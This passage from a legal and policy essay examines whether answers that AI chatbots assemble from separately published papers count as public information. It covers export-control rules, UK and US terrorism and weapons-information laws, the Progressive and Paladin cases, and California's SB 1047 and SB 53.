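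The case is a weak precedent because no higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning. While the magazine's appeal was pending, it emerged that reports with some of the same information had been on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information from another amateur, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. Sceptics can fairly cite this outcome as evidence that suppressing such information is futile, since at least two amateurs had worked out much of it. The Nth Country Experiment suggests a limit to that argument, because the physicists had a design on paper but no plutonium.

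In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, even if the information is public. A 2019 amendment added viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the act gives journalism and academic research as examples.

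In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords narrowed the offence by holding that the information must by its nature be designed to give practical assistance to a terrorist. It reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to punish people for having information that the public uses every day, such as a street map, even if a terrorist would also find it useful. The test depends on what the information is for, so a bomb manual is still covered even if many websites publish it.

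Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code grew partly out of the Justice Department's 1997 study of bomb-making manuals. It makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, either intending that the information be used for a federal crime of violence or knowing that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the information was secret or hard to find, so someone can commit the offence by handing a friend a library book if he knows the friend is planning such a crime. A chemistry teacher who has no such knowledge or intent does not commit the offence by teaching.

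An earlier civil case rests on similar reasoning. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. To get a quick ruling on free speech, the publisher accepted for the sake of argument that it had intended to help criminals. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher in those circumstances. Few publishers would make that concession, and an AI company would not.

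### One answer made from five papers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about an organism on the export control lists. The chatbot's answer combines findings from five published papers that don't cite one another, and it corrects a wrong figure in one of them. The correct figure might come from a sixth publication, or the model might have inferred it, for example because the paper's numbers are inconsistent and only one value would reconcile them.

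| Rule | Is the answer public? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US commerce rules | The separate facts are; an inferred figure is not until someone publishes it | Whether the connected whole is a new piece of technology |
| US arms rules, if the subject is military | Much the same, with narrower routes to becoming public | The same question |
| EU export rules | The separate facts are; new conclusions probably are not | How new an answer must be |
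| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | Whether "it" means the facts or the finished answer |
| SB 53 | Doubtful, unless some other source has already joined the papers | How similar a "substantially similar form" must be |
| Executive Order 13526 | The compilation can be secret, but only if it is government information | Whether correcting a figure reveals an "association" |
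| UK Terrorism Act, section 58 | Makes no difference | Whether the answer is designed to help a terrorist |
| 18 USC 842(p) | Makes no difference | What the person who supplied it knew or intended |

Under the commerce rules, the company has a good argument if the right figure comes from a sixth publication. Every statement in the answer has then been published, and section 734.7 has no counterpart to the compilation rule for secrets. The government could reply that the connected procedure is itself technology and that nobody has published it. The company's position is weaker if the model inferred the figure, because at least one useful item is then new. The research exemption wouldn't help either, since nobody intends to publish a private chat.

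Under these rules, sending the inferred figure to one user abroad might require a licence, but posting the whole answer on an open website would make it "published" and so remove it from control. EU law prevents this because it counts making controlled technology available online to people outside the EU as an export. Fouchier needed his licence for this reason, even though he intended to make the information public.

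The exemption in SB 1047 would have depended on the meaning of "the information". If the term meant the five sets of facts, free papers would probably qualify as a public source. If it meant an answer that combines and corrects those facts, an ordinary person might have little chance of producing it, judging by how novices with only web search did in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

If a model combines five papers and corrects an error in one of them, the correction may matter more under SB 53 than the combination. The five papers are not obviously similar in form to a single answer without the error. A developer could strengthen its case for the exemption by finding a review article that covers four of the five papers and gives the right figure. Similarity is a matter of degree, and the statute does not specify how close the match must be.

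The last two rules depend less on the answer itself and more on the people involved. In Britain, anyone could probably keep the five papers lawfully, because they are ordinary scientific literature with ordinary uses. An answer that rearranges them into a plan for an attack looks much more like something designed to help a terrorist, and a user who saved it would need a reasonable excuse. In the United States, section 842(p) would apply to someone who passed the answer to a person they knew to be planning an attack. It is harder to apply to the chatbot's developer, because a company that answers millions of strangers automatically seldom knows what any one of them intends. The company's position could change if a user states a violent purpose and an employee reads it.

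### Whether the exemption should cover assembled answers

The best argument for exempting assembled information is that assembling information is the job of authors, teachers and librarians. A rule that denied public status to any useful combination of public facts would cover review articles, textbooks and much of Wikipedia. Some of this work helps medical research, as Swanson's did.

Another argument for the exemption is that it makes the law more predictable. An author can check whether a fact has been published, but can't easily tell whether an official will see a new association in five facts placed side by side. People who face prison for guessing wrongly tend to say less than the law allows. Fouchier complained that hundreds of papers a year on listed organisms would need permits if other EU countries followed the Dutch court. He had an interest in making the burden sound heavy, but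 a licensing office would have to read each of those papers to find the few dangerous ones.

An exemption for anything whose parts are public rests on the assumption that the parts are easy to combine, but evidence from novices and from biologists working outside their speciality suggests that they often aren't. Judge Warren and Enemark reached a similar view about human authors, and the American classification system depends on that view. The exemption also works badly for corrections, because a regulator who finds the right figure online may call it public and overlook the work of choosing it.

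How broad an exemption should be depends largely on what the law does to information outside it. If the law forbids people to publish or makes them seek permission, a broad exemption is worth its drawbacks, because officials will make mistakes that silence people. Enemark thinks governments should at least have an option between refusing publication and allowing it in full. He suggests a permit for "targeted export", which would let scientists share findings with selected recipients who need them. AI companies do something comparable when they offer their strongest models only to vetted users.

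SB 53 regulates companies' assessments of their own products, so the exemption is much less needed there to protect speech. Requiring a developer to find out whether its model's summaries help people make weapons doesn't restrict what anyone may say. The exemption's present wording could even discourage developers from finding out, since a company may stop looking once it has found the separate facts on the web.

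A better test for this purpose, used in California's first draft of SB 1047, is whether the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. But testing for this can be slow and expensive, as the Boston laboratory trial was, and that trial still left a wide range of possible effects. Written trials are quicker, and a legislature could require them without settling every dispute about what counts as public, but it would have to specify the baseline. A developer that gave its control group the five papers could make almost any assembled answer look redundant, as the Long-Form Virology result suggests. The fairer comparison is with someone who has a search engine and doesn't yet know that the five papers exist.
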